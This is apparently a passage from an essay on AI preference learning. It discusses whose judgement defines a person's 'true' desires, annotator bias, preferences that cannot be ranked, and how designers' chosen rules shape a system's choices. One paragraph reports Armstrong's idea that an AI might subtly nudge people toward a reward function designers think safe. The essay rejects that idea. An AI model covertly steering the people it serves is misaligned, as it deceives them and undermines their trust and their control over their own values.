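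Critics have questioned the explanation more than the finding. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, an online discussion of the review, Origgi suggests that belief in a good true self protects people's reputations, and Deroy suggests that it is part of a general over-optimism about oneself. One reply is that people are just as generous about the true selves of others, which doesn't protect their own reputation. Deroy might still be right if the optimism is about human morality in general. The disagreement hardly matters to a designer, because on any of these accounts an observer's opinion of what someone truly wants depends partly on what the observer thinks is good.

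It matters who makes the judgment. If the woman says that the real her doesn't want biscuits, she is telling the system what she values, which is what it needs to know, but a designer who says this about her may be reporting their own view of biscuits.

### Learning from other people's judgements

Companies often train AI models on human judgements, and a model that learned from strangers' opinions about what someone "really" wants would learn the strangers' values too. Adding more judges wouldn't remove the problem. In Lee and Feldman's whole sample, the average rating was 5.88 for the changes expected to appeal to liberals and 5.51 for the others, so a model trained on those ratings would learn that the true self leans liberal. But the sample contained nearly twice as many liberals as conservatives. Giving the two groups equal influence, and leaving out everyone else, would produce averages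 of 5.84 and 5.76, so most of the lean comes from who took part.

Balancing the judges makes the average judgment fairer to both groups, but doesn't make it accurate for an individual. A man who regards his faith as the core of who he is doesn't benefit from a model that predicts the midpoint between the views of his admirers and his critics.

Researchers would do better to ask annotators to predict whether a particular person would take the pill, then compare the predictions with what that person says. Annotators would still bring their own values to the task, but the comparison would reveal their mistakes. Asking them what the person truly wants provides no such check. Asking them to explain their answers probably wouldn't provide one either, since few people say they judge by what is good.

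### When preferences won't convert

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute the assumption, shared by most of these proposals, that preferences are the right starting point. Like Edelman and colleagues, they object that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. They add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a system that knows only the rankings is unlikely to extend them to new situations in ways people would endorse.

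They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. The woman first evaluates the biscuit by several standards, perhaps pleasure, health and not being distracted. She then trades these off against one another, as far as she can, and finally decides. On this view, a weight of 40 or 30 comes from the trade-off she made on one particular afternoon, and it may not apply at a wedding, where she would make the trade-off differently.

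Sometimes a person may be unable to rank two options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better job offer would settle the choice, and it probably wouldn't. The paper cites experiments showing that people do have gaps like this in their preferences.

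If the woman's craving and her wish to lose it are related in that way, she has no exchange rate for the system to learn, and any value of *k* comes from the designers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to ways of representing preferences that leave such gaps visible, including ranges in place of single numbers. Suppose the system allows *k* to be anything from 0.8 to 1.5. The remaining craving is 16 at the low end of that range and 0 at the high end. Her health concern is 15, so the low end favours the biscuit and the high end favours the apple. The system can then tell that the choice is hard, which a single number would have hidden. The designers still have to choose the ends of the range, but a mistake there matters less than a mistake in a single value.

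Their larger proposal is that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected, rather than try to maximise anyone's preferences. This seems promising for some disavowed desires. People might well agree that a good assistant doesn't order cigarettes for someone who has asked for help to quit. They would find it harder to agree on what it should do when a smoker asks for help on Monday and for cigarettes on Tuesday. Negotiation moves that decision from the designers to a group in which the smoker is only one member.

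### Limiting the designer's influence

One remedy is to let people change the rule. Armstrong's procedure gives them only partial control, because its default method still decides how much their views count. With full control, a preference could increase its own weight. Suppose the woman says that her considered views should count double. That is itself a considered view, so it should count double, which strengthens the case for doubling the others, and so on. Armstrong would give people more control if someone found a method that prevented this and always reached an answer. Even then, the remedy would work only if people had views about such rules, and it would not address Dai's concern that their views may be terrible.

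Armstrong also suggests involving people in building their own reward function, so that they are more willing to accept it. He wonders whether, if the result were known to be fairly safe, we might want the AI to nudge people subtly towards it, because people tend to reject any machine's account of what they really want. A reader replied that it would be better to let people make the changes they ask for and learn from the results, since anyone who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. The reader's suggestion seems to me both better and safer, especially since "fairly safe" would only be the designers' opinion.

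A more cautious system could run several rules and act only where they agree. The woman's love of jokes stays at 40 or more whether the system ignores her meta-preferences, applies them first or averages over the orders, so it can keep suggesting comedies. With the original weights, two of the three rules give her a biscuit and the other gives her an apple, so the system would leave her snack alone. Comparing rules is a good way to find decisions that depend on the designers' choice of rule, but the designers also choose which rules to run. If they include one that discards every automatic pleasure, the rules no longer agree about jokes. If they include the perverse reading of behaviour, on which people want the opposite of whatever they choose, the rules will agree about almost nothing. The rules can also agree on a wrong answer if they share a mistake, such as relying on a craving measured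 only at four in the afternoon.

When the rules conflict, the system could tell her. It might explain that she gets a biscuit if it treats her wish as mild and an apple if it treats it as firm, and ask which she would prefer from now on. This is probably the best remedy for someone like her, who has thought about the craving and wants help with it, because it leaves the decision to the person whose verdict the system was trying to predict. It assumes that she can follow the explanation and that the wording doesn't influence her, though "mild" and "firm" may already do so. Timing is also still a problem, since she may choose the apple at nine and regret the arrangement at four. And the system couldn't consult her about every conflict, because nobody wants to answer such a question before each snack.

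For everything else, the system needs a default, and the one that sounds most modest, leaving desires alone, can mean two things. The system could keep bringing her biscuits, which treats the craving as a reason like any other, or it could stop bringing them without trying to change her, which treats the craving as if she had disavowed it. People who have never thought about a taste would presumably want the system to keep satisfying it, while a smoker who has been trying to quit for years would want it to stop bringing cigarettes.

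People may also be happier with different defaults. *True to which self* (nine main studies and two pilots, with 3,264 participants in all) found that the more people rely on reason over feelings, the more satisfied they are with having resisted a temptation. A short questionnaire could therefore help a system choose a default for each person. But the designers would first have to decide that satisfaction is the right test of a default, and a person can be satisfied with giving in to a craving that she would still pay to be rid of.
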